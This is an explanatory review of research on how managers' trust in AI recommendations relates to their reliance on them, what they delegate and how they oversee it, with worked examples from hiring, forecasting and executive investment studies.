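# How managers' trust in AI shapes reliance, delegation and oversight

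## What do trust, reliance, delegation and oversight mean when a manager uses AI?

Managers in many companies now get recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI) systems when they make decisions. A system might suggest a price, forecast next month's sales or score a job applicant. Researchers in management, psychology and computer science study how much weight managers give these recommendations, which decisions they hand over to AI, and how closely they check its output. Trust, the usual explanation for these choices, explains less than one might expect, partly because people use the word to mean several different things.

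Hiring is a convenient setting for distinguishing trust, reliance, delegation and oversight, because AI is already common there. More than 90% of employers use some automated system to filter or rank applications, according to the World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025), and Goldman Sachs received 315,126 applications for its 2024 internship.

Suppose a sales manager has one post to fill and 400 applications. Her company's software predicts how well each applicant would sell, scores them from 0 to 100, and marks everyone above 70 for interview. One applicant scores 82. The manager's trust is what she expects of that score before she acts on it. If she invites the applicant because of the score, she is relying on it, even if she thinks the software is junk and uses it only because head office wants her to. If she lets the software reject everyone below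 70 without looking at their applications herself, she has delegated that part of the decision. Oversight is the checking and control she keeps, such as reading a sample of the rejected applications, approving the interview list, or being able to put someone back on it.

### Trust as an attitude

The standard definitions go back to a theory about trust between people. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable" to another party's actions. The trusting party expects the other to do something important to it, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, as a supervisor does when an employee could botch a big account.

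They traced this willingness to judgements about the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a brilliant analyst may deserve trust with a spreadsheet and none with a nervous customer. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means sticking to principles which that person finds acceptable. (People also differ in how readily they trust anyone at all, which Mayer and colleagues called propensity.)

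Ability applies to software easily enough, but benevolence and integrity fit less well. A hiring score has no goodwill toward the manager, and Mayer and colleagues restricted their definition to parties whom a person perceives as acting with volition. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. *Trust and AI weight* (2025), a pair of surveys of business students in south China, most of them managers, cites a common substitute in which people judge technology by its functionality, reliability and helpfulness. A manager may still judge the benevolence and integrity of the firm that built the score or the employer that bought it, but is then trusting that firm or employer rather than the AI.

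Mayer and colleagues also insisted that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" The sales manager might trust the score to screen out hopeless applications but not trust it at all to choose between two finalists.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapted the idea to machines, and much AI research uses their version. They define trust as an attitude rather than a willingness. It is the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Lee and See used a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs produce an attitude, the attitude produces an intention, and the intention produces behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, so trust, they wrote, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance".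 The distinction matters because a researcher who defines trust as the intention or the behaviour cannot separate its effect from the effects of workload or self-confidence, which act later in the chain.

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how capable the system is. A person who overtrusts a system expects too much of it, and one who distrusts it expects too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. By contrast, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so gave up much of the benefit.

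A manager's trust in the hiring score can be roughly right on average and still be wrong for nearly every applicant. Suppose the score predicts well for people with sales experience and hardly at all for people changing careers. A manager who trusts it moderately for everyone trusts it too little for the first group and too much for the second. Her trust has low resolution, which is Lee and See's term for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability.

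Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argued that although trust comes in degrees, the decision to delegate is all-or-nothing: "either trust is sufficient or it is not". How much trust is sufficient depends on the possible gain, the possible damage, and the person's appetite for risk. In the fuller version of their model, which *Trust and AI weight* uses, a person first evaluates the agent, then decides to rely on it, then delegates. Mayer and colleagues had proposed a similar threshold, at which a person takes the risk once her trust exceeds the risk she perceives.

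A threshold makes data on trust harder to interpret. One manager's trust may rise from 4 to 5 on a six-point scale without changing what she does, while a much smaller rise may lead another to delegate everything. Oversight can also lower the threshold. Mayer and colleagues treated monitoring as evidence that a person has not taken the risk, but a manager who can reinstate any rejected applicant faces less risk, so by their model she needs less trust before she lets the software reject applicants.

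### Ways to divide a decision between a manager and an AI

What a manager can delegate depends on how the company has set up the decision. In *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019) distinguished three arrangements: full delegation to the AI, a sequence in which one side passes its result to the other, and an aggregated decision in which both judge the same case and a rule combines the results. They compared human and AI decision-making on five factors: how specific the search for a solution is, how well people can interpret the process and the outcome, how many alternatives there are, how quickly the decision must be made, and how replicable it is. With 315,126 applications, for example, there are too many alternatives for people to read every file.

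Hiring is often done in stages. Becker (2023), in *Fewer Headaches, Better Candidates*, reported on a study by Ishita Chakraborty of the Wisconsin School of Business, in which AI screens out the weakest candidates for sales jobs before managers choose among the rest. This is full delegation for the applicants screened out, since no manager sees them unless somebody samples the rejects, even if the process as a whole is naturally described as a human decision with AI help. The order can also be reversed, with managers drawing up a shortlist and the AI picking from it.

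For aggregated decisions, *Human-AI Ensembles* (2023) lists averaging as the usual rule for numerical answers, and a quorum, a plurality or unanimity as the usual rules for categories such as hire or reject. With one manager and one AI, unanimity gives each a veto. The respondents in *Trust and AI weight* read an example of averaging in which the manager gives applicant A an interview score of 80 and applicant B a 90, while the AI gives A a 90 and B an 80. The manager's and the AI's scores count equally, so both applicants end up with 85.

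If the AI's share is instead 30 percent, about what managers prefer in surveys, applicant A gets 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 = 83 and B gets 87, so the manager's favourite wins. In general, an AI with weight *w* reverses the manager's ranking of two applicants only if the gap between its scores is more than (1 − *w*)/*w* times the gap between hers, or about 2.3 times at 30 percent. If the two gaps are usually similar in size, a manager can give the AI 30 percent of the weight without it ever changing her decision.

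### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Observers can't see a willingness, so Mayer and colleagues thought that measuring trust would take a survey or something similar, whereas measuring risk taking would take records of what people did. Later questionnaires have not always kept the two separate. *Trust and AI weight* used three items on a six-point scale, one of which was "How likely are you to accept decision-making advice from AI?" That question is about reliance, so a trust score that includes it will rise and fall with other answers about using AI, partly because the questions overlap.

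The same surveys recorded *decision weight*, the share of a joint decision that a manager says the AI should have. Respondents chose it on a slider from 0 to 100 percent. The slider gives an exact number, but the choice has no consequences for the respondent or any real applicant. The number is also ambiguous, because 30 percent could mean a modest influence on every hire or the final say on three hires in ten.

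Laboratory researchers often prefer *weight of advice*, because it comes from what people do with a number:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Say the manager guesses that an applicant will close 100 sales in the first year. The AI forecasts 140, and she settles on 112. She moved 12 of the 40 sales between her guess and the forecast, so her weight of advice is 12 ÷ 40 = 0.3. Zero means she ignored the forecast and 1 means she adopted it. The ratio falls outside that range if she moves past the forecast or away from it, and it is undefined if the forecast matches her first guess.

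Weight of advice does not take the actual outcome into account, so the manager's is 0.3 whether the applicant goes on to close 105 sales or 150. If the applicant closes 105, her first guess was off by 5 and her revised one is off by 7, so she would have done better to ignore the AI. If the applicant closes 150, she has cut her error from 50 to 38, but adopting the forecast would have cut it to 10. An average weight of advice can also mislead, because a person who moves 30 percent of the way toward every forecast has the same average as one who fully adopts three forecasts in ten and ignores the rest.

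Companies are more likely to have a log of *overrides*, the cases in which a manager replaced the recommendation with her own decision. The remaining cases give the rate of agreement, or adherence. Both measures are easy to count and easy to misread. If 90 of 100 yes-or-no recommendations are right, two managers could each override 10 with very different results. One reads every file and overrules only the 10 mistakes. The other reads nothing and overrules every tenth recommendation, which on average means 9 good ones and 1 bad one.

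| | Manager follows the AI | Manager departs from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right (90 cases)** | Appropriate reliance. Careful manager: 90. Careless manager: 81. | Underreliance. Careful manager: 0. Careless manager: 9. |
| **AI wrong (10 cases)** | Overreliance. Careful manager: 0. Careless manager: 9. | Appropriate departure. Careful manager: 10. Careless manager: 1. |

Both managers agree with the AI 90 percent of the time, but the careful one gets all 100 decisions right and the careless one gets 82, fewer than the 90 she would have got by approving everything. Perfect agreement is just as hard to interpret, because in a month when the AI makes no mistakes, a manager who checks every file and one who approves every file without checking leave identical logs. Their logs will differ only when the AI next makes a mistake.

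Filling in the table requires knowing which recommendations were right. This is a serious obstacle in hiring, because the company finds out how well applicants can sell only if it hires them.

A manager's agreement with a correct AI recommendation doesn't show that the AI influenced her, because she may have reached the same verdict before she saw it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes a method that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 to address this problem. Researchers record a person's first decision, show the AI's advice, and look only at the cases where the two conflict. They can then count how often people with a wrong first answer switch to correct advice, and how often people with a right first answer reject wrong advice. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed take this approach. They also concluded that ratings of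 trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. However, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, so the review offers little evidence about managers. About a third of the experiments used a simulated AI.

Time spent checking is the most direct sign of oversight. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025) tracked the mouse movements of people who screened creative proposals with AI recommendations. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on an objective criterion, screeners who engaged more deeply with the recommendation overrode it more often, especially when the AI gave its reasons in words. Real scrutiny should produce this pattern, but screeners who already doubt a recommendation will probably spend longer on it too, and they can still make the wrong decision after examining it at length. Time and mouse movements therefore measure attention better than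 judgement.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

A manager's behaviour can fail to match her trust in an AI for reasons that have little to do with the AI, most obviously lack of time. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but don't because they are too busy or because engaging it takes more effort than it is worth. In the hiring case, workload probably has the opposite effect. The score is already on the screen and reading the application takes longer, so a tired manager relies on the score more without trusting it more.

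Rules and incentives can also make a manager rely on AI she doesn't trust. Mayer and colleagues pointed out that people cooperate with coworkers they distrust when a powerful boss would punish a betrayal, when controls remove the risk, or when they have no alternative. They were writing about employees, but almost the same point applies to AI. If company policy requires the manager to interview everyone who scores above 70, she will adhere perfectly whatever she thinks of the score. A bonus for filling the post within a month could have much the same effect.

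Castelfranchi and Falcone noted that when delegation fails, a person may suffer shame and a bad reputation as well as the failure of the task. Fear of blame can push a manager towards or away from following the AI, depending on what her company blames people for. If she hires somebody who scored 35 and the hire does badly, the log records that she overruled the system, and next time it is safer for her to follow the score regardless of what she thinks of it. But if her colleagues would think her foolish for leaving a hire to software, the same fear will make her overrule advice she trusts. These arguments about mechanisms come mostly from theory and from the operation of machinery, so we can't tell from them how strong each pressure is among managers.

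### Early findings: aversion and appreciation

The two best-known early results on whether people follow algorithms seem to contradict each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. People who had seen the algorithm perform were especially reluctant to use it, even when they had seen it beat the human, because they lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. This fits older evidence cited in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same researchers. A 2003 survey of 240 firms by Sanders and Manrodt found that many firms did not use algorithms for forecasting and that those that did made fewer errors. In experiments from 2006 and 2009, people gave experts' forecasts more weight than algorithms'.

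Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the reverse. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The experiments measured weight of advice, which is how far people move their estimates toward the advice they receive. Dietvorst and colleagues measured which of two forecasters people chose, and found the strongest aversion after people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. These differences make the two results less opposed than they seem. The same person could move an estimate toward an algorithm's forecast, then refuse to use the algorithm after seeing it miss badly.

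## Do managers who trust AI more give it more weight?

In surveys, managers who say they trust AI also tend to say that it should have a larger share in decisions, and the relationship is fairly strong. It is much weaker when people have actual advice to follow or ignore, and it almost vanished in an experiment that paid 143 managers to forecast sales.

### How much say managers want AI to have

In *Human-Machine Collaboration in Managerial Decision Making*, Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues (2021) asked managers how they felt about different ways of dividing a decision between people and machines. On average, the managers favoured giving people about 70 percent of the decision and machines 30 percent. Acceptance rose as the human share grew toward 70 percent and then levelled off.

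The levelling off means that 30 percent is the most weight a manager will tolerate giving the machine, rather than the share she particularly wants it to have. She is equally content with a 90/10 split and a 70/30 split, but objects when the machine gets more than 30 percent.

The average also hides disagreement. Haesevoets and colleagues found groups of managers who reacted differently to the same split of weight between human and AI. If a third of a company's managers would give an AI no weight, a third would give it 30 percent and a third 60 percent, the average would be 30 percent, but imposing 30 percent on everyone would please only the middle group.

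Haesevoets, Verschuere and colleagues (2024) followed up with three studies of UK respondents in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* They wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to advise these people rather than decide by itself. They were more comfortable with AI in decisions with little ideological charge. *Trust and AI weight* puts the preferred share across the 2021 and 2024 work at 25 to 30 percent. The UK respondents were reluctant to give AI more weight even though most of them had no authority to protect in the public decisions they were judging, so a wish to protect their own authority may not explain why managers want to keep 70 percent.

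### Trust and stated weight in hiring and performance reviews

In 2025, *Trust and AI weight* examined whether trust explains why some people give AI more weight than others, which neither the 70/30 split nor the UK results show. It used a scenario and a slider adapted from the 2021 work. Study 1 asked 111 MBA students to imagine that their company had introduced an AI "colleague" to share hiring decisions with them. Study 2 asked another 210 to imagine the same arrangement for pay and performance reviews. The abstract describes all of them as managers, but 44 percent of the first group and 39.5 percent of the second were ordinary employees.

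The students gave the AI an average of 41.7 percent of the weight in hiring and 48.6 percent in performance reviews. The correlation between trust and weight was 0.55 in Study 1 and 0.56 in Study 2. These correlations are strong by the standards of survey research, but trust statistically accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in weight in each study (the correlation squared).

Both averages are well above the 30 percent from 2021. One possible reason is the 50/50 example in the instructions, since people who have just seen a number often choose one close to it. Attitudes to AI may also have warmed in four years, or MBA students in south China may be more open to it. The example is a bigger problem for the averages than for the correlations, because everyone in a study read the same one.

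The published correlations imply that, in both studies, managers gave AI about 7 points more weight than other employees did. However, the paper does not report the correlation between trust and weight for managers alone, so its main result describes managers and other employees together.

For Study 2 the paper also estimates a *direct effect*. Among people equally willing to collaborate with AI, each extra point on the six-point trust scale went with 7.7 more points of weight, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.1 to 11.4. Take a manager with average trust (4.28) who gives the AI the average weight of 48.6 percent. She scores employee A at 80 and employee B at 90, and the AI scores them the other way round:

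- Employee A: 0.514 × 80 + 0.486 × 90 = 84.9
- Employee B: 0.514 × 90 + 0.486 × 80 = 85.1

Her favourite stays just ahead. A colleague with one more point of trust would give the AI about 56.3 percent. If he and the AI disagreed in the same way, the result would flip:

- Employee A: 0.437 × 80 + 0.563 × 90 = 85.6
- Employee B: 0.437 × 90 + 0.563 × 80 = 84.4

The person the AI rated highest now ranks first, and in the scenario a higher score means higher pay. The order changes only because the weight on the AI's rating crosses 50 percent. The same one-point difference in trust would not change the ranking if the two managers gave the AI 20 and 28 percent weight. One point is also a large difference, slightly more than the standard deviation of 0.88.

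The paper appears to have misinterpreted the negative correlation between experience of working with AI and trust in it (−0.23 in Study 1 and −0.22 in Study 2). In Study 1, 27 percent of the sample had such experience and the variable's mean was 1.73. In Study 2, the figures were 39 percent and 1.61. Those means fit only if 1 stood for "yes" and 2 for "no", so the negative correlation means that people with experience trusted AI more, by roughly 0.4 of a point. The paper's interpretation would also imply that people who had worked with AI were much less familiar with it (−0.42 and −0.51), which makes little sense. Even with the coding corrected, we can't tell whether using AI builds trust or whether people who already trust AI are quicker to use it.

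### Does trust work through willingness to collaborate?

*Trust and AI weight* argues that trust makes people willing to collaborate with AI, which leads them to give it more weight. In this account, willingness is a *mediator*, a step through which trust has its effect. The argument builds on Castelfranchi and Falcone's sequence from evaluation to delegation. The surveys measured willingness with three statements, including "I plan to collaborate with AI frequently for decision-making."

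In Study 1, people with one standard deviation more trust averaged 0.61 standard deviations more willingness. Among people with equal trust, those with one standard deviation more willingness gave AI 0.35 standard deviations more weight on average. The indirect effect of trust on weight through willingness was therefore 0.61 × 0.35 ≈ 0.21, though this estimate is imprecise (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.40). The direct effect of trust was 0.35, so willingness accounted for a bit more than a third of the total effect.

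However, these calculations assume that the steps happen in a particular order. People who already give AI a large say at work may instead become keen to collaborate with it, and then report that they trust it. Three correlations from Study 1 are enough to compare the two explanations, leaving out the control variables: 0.68 between trust and willingness, 0.58 between willingness and weight, and 0.55 between trust and weight.

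- Trust → willingness → weight: 0.68 × (0.58 − 0.68 × 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.68²) ≈ 0.26
- Weight → willingness → trust: 0.58 × (0.68 − 0.58 × 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.58²) ≈ 0.32

The indirect effect is larger when the causal order is reversed. This is also true in Study 2, where the effect is about 0.30 in the reversed order and 0.22 in the paper's order. Finding an indirect effect is therefore very weak support for the paper's order. The larger effect doesn't establish the reversed order either, because the size of an indirect effect doesn't show which way the causes run. General enthusiasm for technology could also raise all three answers without any of them affecting the others.

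Two of the trust questions add to the problem because they overlap with reliance. One is about accepting AI's advice, and the other is about how secure the person feels following AI's decisions. People also answered all the questions in one sitting, so anyone who tends to pick high numbers would have pushed the correlation up.

A better test would involve changing some managers' trust at random and then observing their real decisions. It is hard to change trust alone, because the obvious way to raise it is to show managers that the AI has a good record, and a good record is itself a reason to follow the AI's advice, whether or not trust as a feeling or attitude changes.

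### Seeing the AI as having free will

In Study 2, *Trust and AI weight* adds the claim that people feel threatened by an AI that seems to choose its own goals, so trust does less to make them willing to work with it. Participants rated five statements about AI's free will, including "AI has free will" and "AI has the ability to make decisions." The indirect effect of one point of trust on the weight they gave AI was 4.8 points when they perceived its free will as low and 3.3 points when they perceived it as high.

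That 1.5-point difference passes the paper's statistical test but is small next to the direct effect of 7.7 points, which the model treats as the same for everyone. With the direct effect included, an extra point of trust was associated with about 12.6 more points of weight at low free will and 11.1 more at high free will.

Perceived free will correlated with the weight people gave the AI at 0.54, almost as strongly as trust did. People who rated the AI's free will one point higher gave the AI roughly 10 points more weight. Perceived free will also correlated with trust (0.45) and willingness to collaborate with the AI (0.46). If people mainly found an AI's free will frightening, we would expect at least one of these correlations to be negative.

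The way the survey measured free will may explain these results more simply. Anyone who doubts that AI has "the ability to make decisions" has a good reason, unrelated to free will, to give it little weight. Participants also filled in the free will scale after setting the slider, so someone who had just handed half the decision to an AI may have felt some pressure to agree that AI can make decisions. The path from trust to willingness to collaborate may be weaker at high free will because people in that group were already more willing to collaborate, which left less room for trust to raise their scores on a six-point scale. The survey can't distinguish this ceiling effect from a feeling of threat.

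### When people have advice to act on

*Managerial advice-taking* (Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, 2024) comes closest to testing the link between trust and behaviour among real managers. Its 143 participants, from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, all had budget responsibility and at least one subordinate. Each played the head of a business unit that makes walking aids and decided how many to produce. The adviser was either a human marketing expert or an AI, which existed only as a description on the screen. Participants earned €1.25 plus a bonus for accuracy that could bring the total to €1.92.

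The managers first saw five years of sales next to the adviser's past forecasts, and rated their trust in the adviser from 1 to 7. They then received a forecast for the coming year and could adjust it. If trust guided their behaviour, managers who trusted the adviser more should have adjusted the forecast less. The correlation between trust and the size of the adjustment was −0.08, in the expected direction but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Trust ratings ranged from 1 to 7 and averaged 4, so a lack of variation in trust does not explain the result.

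The chance to avoid blame did matter. All the managers knew that if a forecast was more than 10 percent off, the board would question their competence and demand a written justification. Some also learned that they could skip the justification if they left the adviser's forecast unchanged. Managers advised by the human expert adjusted the forecast by an average of 2.8 percent when they had this option and 5.1 percent when they didn't. Those advised by the AI adjusted it by 6.0 percent with the option and 5.2 percent without it. Trust can't explain this contrast, because the managers trusted the two advisers about equally. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers expected a superior to accept a human scapegoat more readily than a machine. However, the groups were small (the smallest had 23 managers), and the contrast narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p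 = 0.059).

The near-zero correlation probably understates the role of trust. It pools the human and AI advisers, and it relies on one trust question and one forecast, which are both noisy measures. Aschauer and colleagues also made the forecast bad on purpose, using a method that lags behind growing sales, so even managers who trusted the adviser could see reasons to correct it.

Experiments outside management mostly find that people who trust AI more give its advice more weight, though the strength of the link varies. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, trust correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's recommendation. Participants who trusted the AI more also made less use of the underlying evidence. One participant who looked at it explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." Among dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate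 Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), trust predicted how far they moved toward the AI's answer (weight of advice), but explained only 5.8 percent of the variation.

| Study | People | What researchers compared trust with | Correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust and AI weight*, Study 1 | MBA students, 56% managers | Stated weight in hiring | 0.55 | 30% |
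| *Trust and AI weight*, Study 2 | MBA students, 60.5% managers | Stated weight in performance reviews | 0.56 | 31% |
| *Show me the evidence* | Fact-checking participants | Following the AI's recommendation | 0.43 | 18% |
| *Psychological Factors* | Dermatologists | Weight of advice | 0.24 | 6% |
| Aschauer and colleagues | Managers | Size of adjustment to a forecast (human and AI advisers) | −0.08 | Under 1% |

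We can't attribute the whole decline to the move from what people say to what they do, because the tasks and trust questions differ too much. Still, the largest correlations come from the surveys that only asked people what they would like. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a paper on AI financial advice, recommends measuring trust and reliance separately, and supplementing stated intentions with records of whether people accept, reject or verify the advice.

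*Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024) concludes that trust generally increases the use of advice from both people and AI. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed correlations between trust in automation and dependence on it and found that they were quite low on average. Both findings can be right, because an effect can be positive in most studies and still be too small to predict what a particular manager will do.

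The dermatologists' results also show why giving AI more weight isn't always better. Those who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch from a wrong first answer to correct advice, but less likely to keep a right first answer when the advice was wrong. The paper reports that trust explained 24 and 21 percent of the variation in these two measures, but its own test statistics imply about 6 and 4 percent, so the larger figures look like correlations reported as explained variation. A manager whose trust rises regardless of the AI's accuracy would make better decisions when the advice is right but worse ones when it is wrong.

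### Experiments that change the AI, and experience over years

A few experiments vary the AI and measure both trust and behaviour. Patton and Wickens found that when researchers made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. A manager might therefore report far more confidence in a more reliable version of a forecasting tool but follow it only somewhat more often. The experiments also show how trust and reliance can rise or fall together without one causing the other, since both respond to how well the system performs.

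Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, varied an AI assistant's manner instead. Their 407 participants had to approve or reject a budget that experts recommended for a flood barrier in a fictional city. They then talked to an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued against the experts. Some participants got a warm assistant that used praise and emojis, and some got explanations tied to their jobs or hobbies.

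In every version, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Participants who trusted the assistant more were more likely to go along with it, which is consistent with the surveys. Yet neither warmth nor tailoring changed reliance detectably, and neither had an indirect effect through trust. This is a limited test because the changes in manner barely affected trust, so the study can't show what a large change in trust would do. Yazan and colleagues also asked about trust after the decision, when participants may have been justifying what they had just done. People who rated their own AI literacy higher had less trust in the assistant's competence but relied on it more, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that reliance follows trust.

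*Adjust for Trust* (2025) compares the trust that people report at the end of one decision with whether they accept the AI's recommendation on the next. This measures trust before behaviour, although a good recommendation in the first round could still raise both trust and later acceptance. The paper asks about trust at that moment partly because earlier studies had found that a general propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI assistance. That would make a personality test a poor way for a company to predict which managers will rely on its software.

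Low trust doesn't reliably stop people from following bad advice either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) varied the quality of the advisers in a series of experiments. Participants' ratings mostly matched their behaviour, but in one experiment they rated an unhelpful assistant only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still followed it in 61 percent of the final trials. A company that only surveyed these people's trust would have thought them sceptical enough to resist bad advice.

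There is less evidence from years of use at work. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) studied logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. They had come to trust the system despite knowing its flaws, although inconsistencies and frequent attempts to improve it interrupted this process by making it harder to understand. The study relies on the experts' accounts, not yearly trust scores, so it can't show how much reliance changed as trust grew. It does show that people can trust a system's decision without following it, for reasons a trust scale wouldn't measure. The experts sometimes overrode decisions they knew to be correct, because carrying them out would have been hard on their colleagues.

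## Do senior managers accept AI advice too readily?

Senior managers report more trust in AI than ordinary employees do, and experiments have found that AI advice influences their investment decisions and forecasts. Showing that they accept the advice too readily is harder, because that depends on whether the advice was good. The best-known experiment to compare executives' answers with a real outcome used only one share price.

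### Advice on an R&D investment

Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, gave 150 senior executives a short written case about an investment in research and development. They compared advice from an AI-based system with advice from a human. The AI advice had a positive effect on the executives' choices and gave them a higher opinion of the decision.

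Keding and Meissner attribute the effect to the executives' greater trust in the AI adviser and to their belief that a decision made with AI followed a more structured process. The second explanation doesn't require much faith in the AI's forecasts, because a proposal scored by a system can look carefully analysed even when the score is no better than a colleague's hunch. As in the surveys of business students, though, the evidence that trust caused the effect comes only from participants' answers.

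The title calls this overreliance, but the project in the vignette has no outcome, so the experiment can't show whether the executives who followed the AI were wrong. If AI systems judge R&D projects better than human advisers do, executives should give the AI's advice more weight. The experiment is better evidence that an adviser's identity can change how good a decision seems to the person making it.

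Other experiments have had mixed results on whether managers prefer human or AI advisers. In *Managers' Trust in AI Expert Recommendations*, accounting students playing chief financial officers trusted a human expert more than an AI one, and holding the students more accountable made no significant difference. In a study by Aschauer and colleagues, 143 managers forecasting sales trusted the two about equally. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. If senior managers resemble those professionals, their experience may make them too reluctant to accept AI advice.

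Studies may disagree partly because their participants differ. *Reliance on AI in augmented strategic decision making*, a vignette study of 172 managers in seven countries, found that managers relied more on AI in "tight" cultures, where people are expected to follow shared norms closely. In those cultures, a government's endorsement of AI increased reliance further, although neither the culture nor the endorsement makes a particular recommendation more accurate.

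### Different executives, same advice

Around the same time, Keding and Meissner also studied how executives differ from one another. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* describes how they told 140 US senior executives that an AI system had recommended investing in a new technology. They then asked the executives how likely they were to invest and how much they would commit.

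Executives with some decision-making styles invested up to 18 percent more than others on the same advice. If one executive would commit $10 million, another might commit as much as $11.8 million. Meissner and Keding sorted them into three types:

- *Skeptics* want to understand the details and control the decision themselves. They tend to be too confident in their own judgement and to underrate the AI's.
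- *Interactors* treat the AI as one source among several.
- *Delegators* largely hand the decision to the AI, partly to reduce their own risk if it goes badly.

An average for "executives" therefore mixes people who may rely on AI too little with people who may rely on it too much. Delegators may also follow advice they don't trust much, because it gives them an excuse if things go wrong. In the sales experiment by Aschauer and colleagues, however, managers seemed to use only the human adviser as an excuse, which is some evidence against that motive for following AI.

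The 18 percent is hard to attribute to AI. Because the system recommended investing to everyone, an executive who likes new technology looks the same as one who defers to AI. People who put off decisions may also respond differently to any recommendation, including a colleague's. If the AI had advised half the executives *against* investing, the results could have separated a taste for investing from a willingness to follow the AI. A group with a human adviser would have shown whether the differences were specific to AI.

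### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of Nvidia, a chipmaker whose shares had soared during the AI boom. Each participant looked at a recent price chart and privately forecast the price one month ahead (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). Some then discussed the question with peers while others consulted ChatGPT, before revising their forecasts. The researchers could check the forecasts against the actual price.

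The managers who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to their peers became more conservative and more accurate.

This is the most direct evidence that AI advice can make executives' decisions worse, but the accuracy result depends on one share price on one day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups first forecast $150 on average, and that after the consultations the ChatGPT group goes up to $155 and the peer group down to $148. If the price turns out to be $140, the ChatGPT group's average forecast has become less accurate and the peer group's more accurate. If the price is $160, the opposite is true. Recruiting more managers would not have fixed this, because they would all have been forecasting the same price.

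There is some reason to think the result wasn't just bad luck. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) studied how large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, forecast stock returns over short periods. Individual stocks' returns tend to reverse, but the models were too inclined to forecast that trends would continue. Their forecasts were also too optimistic on average, and the ranges they gave were too narrow. A manager who consulted such a model about a rising stock would probably be told that it would keep rising, with more certainty than the evidence justified. Chen and colleagues also note that people extrapolate in a similar way, so ChatGPT may have reinforced a mistake the managers were already making.

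To measure how heavily managers relied on ChatGPT, researchers need to know what it told each manager, as well as how much each manager's forecast changed. A manager who raises her forecast by $6 has a weight of advice of 0.6 if ChatGPT's forecast was $10 above her first guess, but 0.2 if it was $30 above.

The experiment also had no group that revised its forecasts without consulting anyone, and some managers might have become more confident, or more cautious, just by thinking about the question again. It compares ChatGPT with a peer discussion, which brings together several forecasts. Averaging forecasts often cancels out some of their errors, whether or not they come from humans. Comparing ChatGPT with one colleague might be fairer.

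Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several explanations, including ChatGPT's dependence on past trends, managers' deference to it as an authority, its lack of emotional caution, and the social dynamics of peer groups. Only deference would count as trusting AI too much. The others concern the quality of the advice or the benefits of discussion. The experiment compared two groups, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. It also used a version of ChatGPT from 2025 or earlier, so the size and even the direction of the effect could differ with a newer model.

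### What managers said about AI in 2026

In August 2026, the workplace research and media company Charter surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI at work, all at companies with at least 100 employees. Peck (2026), in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*, gives the share at each rank who said that they trusted AI more than their own judgement:

| Rank | Respondents | Trust AI over own judgement |
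|---|---|---|
| Individual contributors (employees who don't manage others) | 2,952 | 16.3% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Executives (vice presidents and above, owners and founders) | 503 | 32.8% |

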